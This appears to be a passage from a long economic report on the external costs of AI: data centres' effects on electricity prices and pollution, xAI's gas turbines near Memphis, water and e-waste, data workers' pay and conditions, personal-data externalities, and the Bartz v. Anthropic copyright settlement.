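The data centre can raise the market price of power because the grid operator has to call on more expensive plants. Every plant receives the price of the most expensive one running, so if the price rises to, say, 5 cents, the region's other customers pay $100 million more. That money goes to plants that were already running at the same cost, so it is a price effect. The data centre's own payments cover the extra fuel.

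The data centre may also need new power lines that everyone helps to pay for. If the lines cost $50 million a year, the grid charge falls to 4.4 cents, because $550 million is now spread over 12.5 TWh. If they cost $200 million, the charge rises to 5.6 cents. The data centre then pays $140 million towards a grid that it made $200 million more expensive. Its neighbours pay the other $60 million, a real cost that the data centre should bear.

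Finally, the data centre may never open. If the developer cancels after the utility has built the $50 million lines, the utility has to recover $550 million from 10 TWh of sales, so customers pay for lines that nobody uses and the charge rises to 5.5 cents per kWh.

### PJM's capacity auctions

The best-documented price rise is in PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Besides energy, PJM buys capacity, a promise from a power plant to be available when demand is high. It normally buys capacity three years ahead, in an auction that pays every winner the same price. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. The price has stayed above $320 in the three auctions since.

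Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates what each auction would have cost if the demand forecast had left out data centres. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade news site Utility Dive that data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, or 46% of the total. They accounted for $6.3 billion of the newest auction's $16.4 billion. PJM cautions, according to Power Magazine, that these sums overstate what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have long contracts and so avoid the auction price.

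Utility Dive (2026) reported, using the monitor's figures, that data centres' effect on capacity prices was $10.48 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the wholesale price. At that rate, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 a year if its supplier passed the cost on evenly.

So far, most of the money has gone to plants that already existed, which makes it a price effect. Only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity won a contract in the latest auction, less than a third of what the turbines for one of xAI's data centres can produce. If builders could respond quickly, a high price would bring in new plants and then fall. The New Jersey report attributes the slow response to obstacles outside the market and to investors' doubts about whether the data centres will come.

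Those doubts also matter for customers, who will have paid for capacity they did not need if planned data centres don't open on time. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion came from data centres not yet built, according to Utility Dive. In November 2026 the monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

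Shared grid investment is a smaller but real cost in PJM. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimates that customers will pay about $4.4 billion for data-centre transmission projects approved in 2024, Utility Dive reported. In July 2026, advocates from five states complained that a federal order had left open who pays for such upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

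Data centres caused only part of the rise in PJM's prices. Monitoring Analytics (2026) reported that wholesale power cost 50.3% more per unit in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Capacity costs tripled, but from a low level, so they account for only about a third of the increase. About 61% came from energy costs, which also depend on the weather and gas prices.

In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis put more of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how many power plants it needs, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own energy model, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's. Even if its estimate is right, it doesn't contradict the monitor's, because when supply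 is short, either less demand or a better model could lower the price. The two savings may therefore add up to more than the whole price increase.

### Where bills did not rise

Outside PJM, most of the evidence up to 2024 suggests the opposite. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centres made household electricity slightly cheaper in the United States between 2015 and 2024. This is because, as in the example with $50 million of power lines, new customers share the fixed costs of a grid that has room for them.

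A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore needed a factor that attracts data centres but doesn't affect electricity prices in other ways. They used the length of the highways laid out in each state by a 1947 federal plan, because the fibre-optic cables that data centres need tend to follow these highways. They estimate that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowers household electricity prices by 3.5%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%. For 2019–2024 alone, the estimated effect is about half as large.

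The size of the fall is doubtful. The method works only if a state's highways are otherwise unrelated to its power prices, after accounting for population and economic output. But states with long highways also tend to be large, and a large state may need more power lines per customer. A simpler comparison of each state with itself over time finds almost no effect. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, which gets much of its funding from electricity companies. It is safer to conclude that data centres did not raise the average American household's price before 2025.

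That result is compatible with the monitor's figures, because the first year of very high capacity prices in PJM began in June 2025, after the study's data end. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, describes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which prices generally rose less where demand grew, with PJM the exception. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in some counties after their first data centre arrived.

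Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced projects built, which would together draw up to 38.9 gigawatts. In their main case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October. A family that used 1,000 kilowatt-hours in one of those months would pay $16.40 more.

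About 68% of that increase comes through the market price, which is a price effect by the distinction above, and 32% through charges for new transmission lines, which are a shared real cost. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which past year's weather the researchers use. If data centres escaped the shared transmission charges, households would pay 1.87 cents more. If projects were cancelled, the market-price part of the increase would shrink proportionally less than demand. It would be 0.67 cents with only a quarter of the announced demand, compared with 1.12 cents with all of it.

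Letting developers build gas plants beside their data centres cuts the increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, but it also moves the exhaust closer to the people who live near those sites.

Data centres used about 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, a share few places match, compared with 5–6% in the United States. The share doesn't show what Irish households would have paid without them. In Virginia, where data centres use over 20% of the electricity, household prices rose about as fast as the national average up to 2024. But if data centre demand disappeared, the remaining customers in a country this dependent on it would have to pay the fixed costs of a grid built for higher demand.

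### From power plant exhaust to cents per kilowatt-hour

Air pollution is an external cost in the strict sense. In *Health-Informed Computing*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimate its monetary cost in four steps.

1. **Emissions.** They divide the country into 14 grid regions and work out what share of each region's electricity goes to data centres. If it is 5%, they attribute 5% of every power plant's emissions in the region to data centres. They add an estimate for the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts.
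2. **Exposure.** COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimates how much of this pollution reaches each county. The main danger is fine particles, which can travel hundreds of miles.
3. **Illness and death.** The model applies results from studies of large populations to estimate extra deaths, heart attacks and asthma symptoms.
4. **Money.** It multiplies each outcome by a standard value. For deaths, economists use what people would pay to avoid a small risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value of one death avoided is $10 million.

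Han and colleagues estimate that data centres caused 433 deaths and a total health cost of $6.67 billion in 2023. Data centres used 176.39 TWh that year, so the health cost was 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with low and high estimates of 2.9 and 4.7 cents. The electricity cost $15.11 billion, or 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A tax equal to the 3.8-cent health cost would have raised that price by 44%.

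Climate damage adds to this. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) used records of about 2,800 individual data centres and valued each ton of carbon dioxide at about $190.

| | Han and colleagues, 2023 | Muller, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 176 TWh | 251 TWh |
| Air-pollution damage per kWh | 3.8 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Climate damage per kWh | Not counted | 8.0 cents |
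| Price of electricity per kWh | 8.6 cents (industrial) | 13.4 cents (commercial) |

The two air-pollution figures differ by a factor of two, and the choice of health study alone could explain the difference. When Muller switches to a study that found a stronger link between particles and deaths, air-pollution damage rises to about 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The value placed on carbon matters even more. Lowering it from $190 to $50 per ton reduces Muller's total from $24.6 billion to $9.9 billion.

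Both studies estimate data centres' emissions using the average for a region's power plants. A new data centre's actual effect depends on which plants run more because of it, and those may be dirtier or cleaner than the average.

These estimates allow a rough test of Buchanan's argument against taxing chips. If a chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 2 kilowatts continuously for five years, they use 87,600 kilowatt-hours. At Muller's 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the damage is about $8,600, well below the markup of roughly $30,000 on a $40,000 Nvidia chip. Pollution from electricity therefore gives little support to a tax on chips, although it can still justify a tax on the pollution itself.

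Some power plants already pay for part of the climate damage they cause. Plants in Ireland need a European Union allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. If an allowance costs $80 and a tonne does $190 of damage, $110 remains unpaid. The unpaid part may be smaller still, because allowances are limited, so a data centre that raises demand for them can force another company to cut its emissions. In Texas, power plants pay nothing for carbon, so the full $190 is unpaid. Muller's total does not subtract what American plants spend on allowances in the states that require them.

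Damage also varies a lot by place. Muller estimates it at 15.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in Iowa and 6.6 cents in Oregon. Places with low carbon emissions do not always have low health costs, because the harm from particles depends on how many people live downwind. Han and colleagues simulated moving one technology company's computing between its 13 American sites to protect health. The estimated health cost fell by 26%, from $393 million to $290 million, while the electricity bill fell by 2%. In the simulation, each site can use up to one and a half times its normal energy, which is hard to arrange when chips are scarce.

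### Gas turbines on a state line

xAI's first Colossus data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee. Its successor, Colossus 2, gets power from a fleet of gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The fleet's capacity was about 1.8 gigawatts in July 2026. Mississippi allowed the turbines to operate as mobile equipment, which exempted them from the permits and emission limits of a power plant.

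Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that engines and turbines produce. They calculated how much more of it there was within 5 kilometres of the turbines than 10 to 20 kilometres away, and compared this difference for April to July 2026 with the same days in the two previous years. The difference had grown by an amount equal to about half the earlier local level. None of 655 other American urban locations had such an unusual increase in any year since 2020.

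The turbines almost certainly caused the increase. It grew as more turbines arrived, extended downwind, and was strongest when the air was still. To produce the same increase, two older power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did.

About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two thirds of them in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The nearest official monitor for nitrogen dioxide with recent data is 25 kilometres away. Qiang and colleagues estimate that particles formed from the exhaust cause about 4.4 deaths a year, a loss they value at $49 million. Using a newer study of the risk from particles would nearly double the estimated number of deaths. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or other direct effects of nitrogen dioxide.

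More than 80% of the deaths are outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines, which affects the state's incentive to require better equipment. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust, and fitting it to every turbine in the fleet that lacks it would prevent about 88% of the deaths. The table gives the health benefit per dollar spent on SCR for a new turbine.

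| Damage counted | Years counted | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 1 | About $0.18 |
| All states | 2 | About $0.33 |
| All states | 30 | $1.49–1.62 |
| Mississippi only | 30 | $0.27–0.29 |

A turbine may spend only one or two years at a site but run for decades as it moves from place to place. A regulator that considers only the turbine's time at its site, or only its own residents, will conclude that SCR is not worth its cost. A Memphis permit for the first Colossus site requires SCR on 15 turbines of a model that also operates in Southaven.

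Per unit of electricity, the fleet does about as much harm as the grid when nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and soot are all counted. The fleet's nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much harm as the grid's, but the grid includes coal plants, which emit more sulphur dioxide and soot. With SCR on every turbine, the fleet would be cleaner than the grid, so the main health problem in Southaven is the missing equipment rather than on-site gas power itself.

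Researchers have documented who lives near other data centres, but they have less evidence that the data centres harm those people. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* counts about 4 million people within a mile of 550 data centres with permits, and finds that pollution there tends to exceed the national median. Developers often build in industrial areas near busy roads, so much of that pollution may come from other sources. The Southaven study provides stronger evidence because it compares the same place before and after the turbines arrived.

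### Water

Data centres look like minor users of water in national totals. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, mostly through evaporation in cooling systems. Public water suppliers in the United States withdraw more than twice that much in a day. Generating electricity for the data centres consumed about twelve times as much water as they consumed on site.

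In 2021, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. The newspaper *The Oregonian* obtained the figure only after a legal fight with the city, which had treated it as a trade secret.

The harm from using water depends on the local supply, even when a data centre's share of use is large. A data centre beside a full reservoir may leave nobody short, while a smaller one that lowers the water table can force farmers to dig deeper wells. Utilities usually charge for pipes, pumping and treatment, and seldom for scarcity, so the price gives a developer little reason to prefer the site by the reservoir. Because the harm varies by site, a single national cost per litre would not be a sensible basis for a tax.

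Saving water can increase electricity use. Evaporation removes heat efficiently, and a data centre that uses closed pipes and fans instead generally needs more power on hot days. This trade-off is worthwhile in a dry place with clean power, but in a wet place that relies on coal, the added air pollution may do more harm than the water savings prevent.

### Chip factories, mines and scrap

Chip factories cause some of the same harm earlier in the chain. Han and colleagues applied their method to a large factory in Chandler, Arizona. Its own emissions cause health damage worth $14–21 million a year, and generating the 1.7 TWh of electricity it uses causes another $12–17 million. The same factory in Licking County, Ohio, would cause $94–156 million of damage a year, about four times the Arizona total.

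The estimate covers ordinary air pollutants. Chip makers also use fluorinated gases to etch and clean silicon, and some of these warm the climate thousands of times as much as an equal weight of carbon dioxide. Other fluorinated chemicals persist in water for a very long time. The COBRA model covers only the mainland United States, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of the exhaust from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

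Evidence on mining is much weaker. Data centres need copper for cables and transformers, and chips contain small amounts of many other metals. A mine can pollute a river or displace a village, but smelters and traders mix its metal with metal from other mines, so chip buyers can rarely tell which mines their metal came from. An average cost per tonne would hide the difference between careful mines and destructive ones.

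Wang and other researchers estimated in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024 that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. The world produced about 62 million tonnes in 2022 alone, so even the high figure is less than 1% of the total over the period. The harm depends on what happens to the equipment. Specialists can recover the metals safely, but workers who burn cables in the open breathe in lead and other poisons. Reselling old chips delays the waste, but they use more electricity than new ones for the same work.

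### Separating AI from other computing

Most of these figures cover all data centres, which also store photographs, process payments and run company websites. Muller applies an estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' electricity, which gives 38 TWh and $3.7 billion of the $24.6 billion in damage in 2025. Cryptocurrency mining causes about a quarter of the damage in the same data.

The 15% figure will soon be out of date. The 2.6 gigawatts of capacity that Anthropic has contracted for would use about 23 TWh a year if it ran continuously, more than half of Muller's figure for all AI in the country. Colossus 2's electricity use does not have to be divided between AI and other uses, because xAI built it for AI.

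A government needs to know AI's share of the electricity that computers use if it wants to tax AI chips in particular, or to weigh AI's total costs against its benefits. It doesn't need that figure to charge for pollution, because a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant does the same harm whether it trains a model or streams a film.

### Jobs and local taxes

Supporters of data centres argue that jobs and tax revenue make up for the damage. Nationally, Muller's damage estimate equals about 5% of the data-processing industry's output. The comparison is much less favourable in some states. Data centres in North Dakota cause $665 million of damage a year, while the industry pays people in the state $44 million. In Virginia, the damage is $4.3 billion and the pay is $4.8 billion.

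These comparisons could understate or overstate the benefits. They leave out what customers elsewhere gain from the computing, but they count a worker's whole pay as a benefit even if the worker could have earned nearly as much in another job. About 80% of the damage is climate damage, which falls mostly on people outside the state. Muller calculates that if AI raised American output by 0.5%, the damage from its electricity would equal 2.4% of the gain.

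Damage is worth preventing whenever that costs less than the harm it causes, however large the gain from the data centre. If a data centre brings in $1 billion and does $50 million of harm that $30 million of equipment would remove, society is $20 million better off with the equipment. Local taxes can compensate the people harmed, but only if the money reaches them. The taxes xAI pays in Mississippi do not go to the people in Memphis neighbourhoods who breathe the exhaust.

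## Interviews, surveys and lawsuits of data workers and creators

Most evidence about the people who supply data for AI comes from what they have told interviewers, journalists and courts. Many data workers signed contracts that forbid them to talk about their work, and those who talk anyway may not be typical. Authors and artists can speak freely, but they often don't know whether a developer used their work.

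### Two markets for data work

In the older market for data work, contractors hire people to label pictures, rate answers and filter violent or sexual material. *Time* magazine's 2023 investigation by Billy Perrigo described Kenyans at the outsourcing company Sama who labelled descriptions of child abuse and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered costs such as managers and infrastructure.

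*"AI Is African Intelligence"* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan data workers as underpaid and reports that some have formed the Data Labelers Association to fight for better treatment.

Similar work exists in rich countries. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 25% relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid.

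A second market has emerged because developers ran short of ways to test their models. Models can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether a program runs, but no such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. So developers pay professionals to write difficult tasks, ideal answers and detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. 卜 reports that about 30,000 professionals work on the data company Mercor's platform each week. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in 2025.

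Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who take these jobs as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and full-time workers who want extra income. Their pay varies widely. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

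| Work | Hourly pay | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling abusive text in Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32–2 | Take-home pay |
| Data work in the United States | $15 | Median in a survey of 160 people |
| Copywriting tasks for Mercor | From $45 | Advertised starting rate |
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | Advertised maximum |

The advertised rates are what a few people could earn and don't reflect what most experts earn over a year. Someone who gets $45 an hour for two days and then waits three weeks for the next project is worse off than someone with a steady job at $15 an hour.

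### Unpaid hours and cancelled projects

The American survey found that two thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. A worker with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. If that worker also waits eight unpaid hours, the pay covers 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

Unpaid waiting moves a business risk from the company to the worker. If contractors had to pay for idle hours, they would have a reason to plan projects better or hire fewer people. They also lack an incentive to ensure quality. In the survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks without enough training, and more than half of those with a time limit for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. A company that saves money by limiting training and time may sell worse data, and some of the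 errors could harm the model's users.

Experts also lose work when projects are cancelled. 卜 describes Katya, a pseudonym for a former journalist who lost her content-marketing job to AI. An AI interviewer screened her for Mercor. She then had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Her managers never said whose model she was training and referred only to "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed. Having just lost one job without notice, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

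Monitoring of data workers is now a legal dispute in Europe. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, a platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at the Paris collective DiPLab found that the records could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

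A worker's agreement to be tracked is a weak defence of the tracking if the worker has to accept it before seeing any work. But if workers know about the trackers and have other offers, their pay may already compensate them for being tracked. The remaining objection is then about privacy rights rather than uncompensated harm.

In the United States, the main legal question is whether data workers are employees. An employer must pay employees at least the minimum wage for all their working time, while an independent contractor can agree to be paid by the task. Workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, claiming the companies had wrongly treated them as contractors. If courts rule that they were employees, the companies may have broken the law by not paying them for some of their hours.

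### Distress from disturbing material

In *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), by the labour-rights group Equidem, 76 data workers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks, depression and substance dependence.

In Kenya, 185 former Facebook moderators sued Meta and Sama. The psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya assessed 144 of them in 2024 and classed 81% as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder. A diagnosis is stronger evidence than a worker's own description of distress, but these moderators were suing over their health, so the figure is a poor guide to how common the illness is among all moderators. It is also hard to tell how much of the illness the job caused, because there is no assessment from before they started or of similar Kenyans in other work. Their job was to remove posts from a social network, which may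 be harder or easier to bear than labelling text for a filter.

Some former moderators have received compensation. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by more than 11,000 American moderators, roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Sama had employed the Kenyan claimants, so they first had to establish that a local court could hear a case against Meta. An appeal court ruled in September 2024 that it could. If workers can sue a client in the country where its contractor employs them, outsourcing protects the client less, and the client has more reason to pay for counselling or shorter shifts.

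### How researchers find the people they interview

No public register of data workers exists, so researchers can't draw a random sample. They usually find participants through unions, online groups, lawyers and other workers. People with complaints are more likely to join such groups, and AWU-CWA, a union that co-wrote the American survey, wants to organise these workers. For both reasons, the findings probably make conditions look worse than they are for the average data worker.

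Fear biases the sample in the opposite direction by keeping some workers from speaking. Equidem approached 215 workers in Colombia and Kenya, and 143 of them refused to be interviewed, many because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Most of the workers in 卜's article also asked for pseudonyms in case of retaliation. If the harshest employers frighten their staff most, the interviews miss the worst cases. They also miss people who became too ill to work and those who left quickly for something better.

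These studies are therefore more reliable for showing that a practice exists than for estimating how many people it affects. Unpaid waiting clearly exists, but a figure of 30% for paid waiting time could easily be 15% or 50% among all American data workers.

Companies such as Scale AI and Mercor could supply better figures, because they know what they pay each person and how long each person works, but they have little reason to publish this. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger write in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (2025) that many firms treat even the names of their suppliers as a strategic secret. Some also play down how much human labour their products need.

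### Are the jobs better than the alternatives?

Defenders of outsourced data work reply that nobody has to take it. They add that wages considered terrible in San Francisco may be good in Nairobi, and that a boycott could leave workers with nothing.

According to *Time*, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour when Sama's staff did the work for OpenAI. They took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, about the same or slightly better once tax is counted. Many Kenyans work informally for less than any legal minimum, so the job may well have been the best one available to Sama's staff.

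Economists expect unpleasant jobs to pay more than pleasant ones that need similar skills, as long as workers know what a job involves and can choose. If receptionists earn about as much as labellers who read descriptions of torture, the labellers get almost nothing extra for the distress, which suggests that they lacked information, choice or both. For example, a person who learns what the texts contain only after giving up another job did not agree to the distress in advance.

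The American survey doesn't report what its respondents could have earned elsewhere. Their $15 an hour is about twice the federal minimum wage but well below the median American wage, which was nearly $24 in 2024. Katya's case suggests that the alternative is sometimes unemployment.

Even a job that leaves the worker better off can burden others. A moderator's children may live with a parent who can't sleep, and a public hospital may pay for the treatment. Public assistance is a less convincing example. Someone who earns $22,620 and receives food aid might need more aid without the job, so the aid is not clearly a cost that the employer has passed to taxpayers.

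### When one person's data reveals another's

Suppliers of data may also accept a low price because other people have already sold similar data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this for personal data.

In the model, a platform wants to predict something about each person, such as what they will buy. Anyone who sells their data gives the platform a noisy measurement of themselves. If two people are alike, the measurement of one also helps predict the other. The correlation between them, ρ, is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

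Suppose perfect knowledge of either Ana or Ben is worth $100 to the platform, and each of them would pay $120 to prevent the platform from having it about themselves. For partial knowledge, both amounts shrink in proportion. Neither should sell their data, because their privacy is worth more to them than the data is to the platform. Let ρ² be 0.8, which means Ana and Ben are very similar.

If only Ana sells, the platform learns half of what there is to know about her, so she demands half of $120, or $60. But her data also reveals 40% of what there is to know about Ben, so he loses $48 of privacy and receives nothing.

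Ben now has less left to protect. Selling his own data would raise the platform's knowledge of him from 40% to 62.5%, so he would accept 22.5% of $120, or $27. Ana's position is the same if she expects Ben to sell. In general, when both sell, each gets

p = v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²)),

where v is the value of complete privacy to the seller. The platform can therefore buy from both for $54, less than the $60 it would pay for one alone. This happens whenever ρ² is above about 0.72.

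| | Only Ana sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|
| Price per seller | $60 | $27 |
| Platform's gain after payment | $30 | $71 |
| Ana's gain or loss | $0 | −$48 |
| Ben's gain or loss | −$48 | −$48 |
| Total for society | −$18 | −$25 |

The $48 that Ben loses when Ana sells is an external cost, because the platform learns something about him without making a deal with him. The fall in his price from $60 to $27 is a price effect, because the platform saves the amount he loses.

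Ana and Ben would both be better off if they refused together. At a price of $27, neither would want to sell first, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The platform can remove this uncertainty by paying Ana the full $60 and then offering Ben $27, and it still gains $38.

A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. A separate tax on each person's sale could solve it, but a government would need to know how much each sale reveals about other people. They also propose an intermediary that removes from each person's data whatever it reveals about others before passing it on.

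The market causes no such loss when each person who values privacy highly is unlike everyone else. And if Ana and Ben each valued privacy at $80, less than the platform's $100, society would gain from both sales, although the platform would get most of the benefit.

### Professionals who train a model to do their own work

The same reasoning may apply to the experts on Mercor, though Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss them. In this extension of their model, one seller's work reveals a profession's know-how.

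Suppose a developer needs 100 tax lawyers to teach a model a routine kind of filing. There are 10,000 tax lawyers, and the finished model will reduce each one's income by $3,000 a year. The developer offers each lawyer $20,000 for work that takes time in which they would normally earn $15,000. Any lawyer who refuses will lose the $3,000 a year anyway, because someone else will take the job. The 100 lawyers who accept gain a total of $500,000 from the work, while the profession loses $30 million a year.

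Even high pay may not account for the effect of this work on colleagues. Many American lawyers already charge clients $300 or more an hour, so $400 an hour for training AI may mostly pay for their time and include little or nothing for that effect. The workers seem aware of the problem. In the American survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% to replace their own.

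In the original model, Ben suffers a real loss of privacy when a platform learns his secrets. Most of the $30 million in the extension is instead a price effect, like the canal owners' losses to the railways, because it goes to clients who pay lower fees when an AI model makes tax filings cheaper. A smaller part is lost without anyone else gaining it, including the months that displaced lawyers spend looking for work and the skills that go to waste.

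Experts also differ from each other more than the example assumes. If the hundredth lawyer knows things that the other 99 don't, the developer will pay more for that knowledge. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly the price of expert data falls as developers buy more of it, and developers don't publish what they spend on it.

Professionals could ask for more if they bargained as a group. This is difficult for freelancers in the United States because they count as independent businesses, which can break antitrust law by agreeing on a price. Employees may form a union, so the dispute about who counts as an employee affects workers' ability to bargain together as well as their claims over unpaid hours.

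### What the court decided in Bartz v. Anthropic

Authors had no chance to set a price for the use of their books. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books without permission. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated three kinds of copying separately in his June 2025 order, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

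| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained language models on the books | Yes | The use was very different from reading a book, and no copies reached users |
| Bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the paper | Yes | The scan replaced a copy that Anthropic owned |
| Downloaded over seven million pirated copies and kept them as a library | No | Each copy replaced one that Anthropic could have bought |

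The authors had argued that AI would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed this was true but said copyright law does not protect authors against competition. He compared their complaint to objecting when schools teach children to write well. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed with this reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled for Meta because the authors in that case had offered too little evidence, but he thought a flood of machine-written books could count against a developer.

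Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $360 million to $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 books in the eventual settlement. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. AP (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books.

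The Anthropic copyright settlement pays about $3,000 per work. The first instalment was about 70% of each award, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. That came to $2,203.56, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*. By default, an author with a traditional publisher gets half of that instalment, or $1,101.78. Because Anthropic sold shares in November, it had to make its final payment of $450 million within 30 days.

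The $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay is better understood as the price of settling a piracy claim than as the first court-recognised value of a book as training data, which is how Faisal describes it. The court had already decided that Anthropic could train on a book it had bought, and the damages Anthropic risked did not depend on how much each book improved Claude. The whole settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

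### Licences and creators' incomes

The order also shows why authors may get little from licensing. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them used, for "many millions of dollars". Authors earn nothing when a used copy of their book is sold. If the ruling stands, a developer has no reason to pay much more for an American licence than the cost of finding, buying and scanning a used copy.

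A licence can still be worth more when it includes something a developer can't get by buying a copy, such as unpublished archives, a steady supply of new articles, or protection from lawsuits. In 2024, HarperCollins let a technology company train on some of its books for a reported $5,000 per title over three years, split equally between author and publisher. The New York Times's 2025 deal with Amazon was reportedly worth $20–25 million a year. In autumn 2025, Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio, and Warner Music settled its lawsuit against Udio's rival Suno. Both settlements included licences, and their undisclosed prices probably reflect legal risk as well as the value of the songs.

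Evidence on creators' incomes is weaker. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. About 800 members answered, a small share of the total, and those who had lost work had more reason to reply.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, avoids that problem by using records from the freelance website Upwork. They compared freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected, such as copywriting, with other freelancers before and after its release. The affected freelancers' monthly earnings fell by about 5% relative to the others. The study covers only one website in the first months after the release, when the technology was much weaker than it is now, so it can't show what has happened to novelists or illustrators since.

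### Copyright and external cost

Whether a developer broke the law, which a court decides, is a separate question from whether it imposed a cost that it ignored in its decisions, which is what an economist wants to know. A developer can do either without doing the other.

Copying a book doesn't use it up, so if Anthropic saved $10 by downloading a novel instead of buying it, the $10 was roughly a transfer from the author and publisher to Anthropic. The court found that illegal, and most people would call it unfair, but the loss to society is the books that writers don't write because they expect not to be paid.

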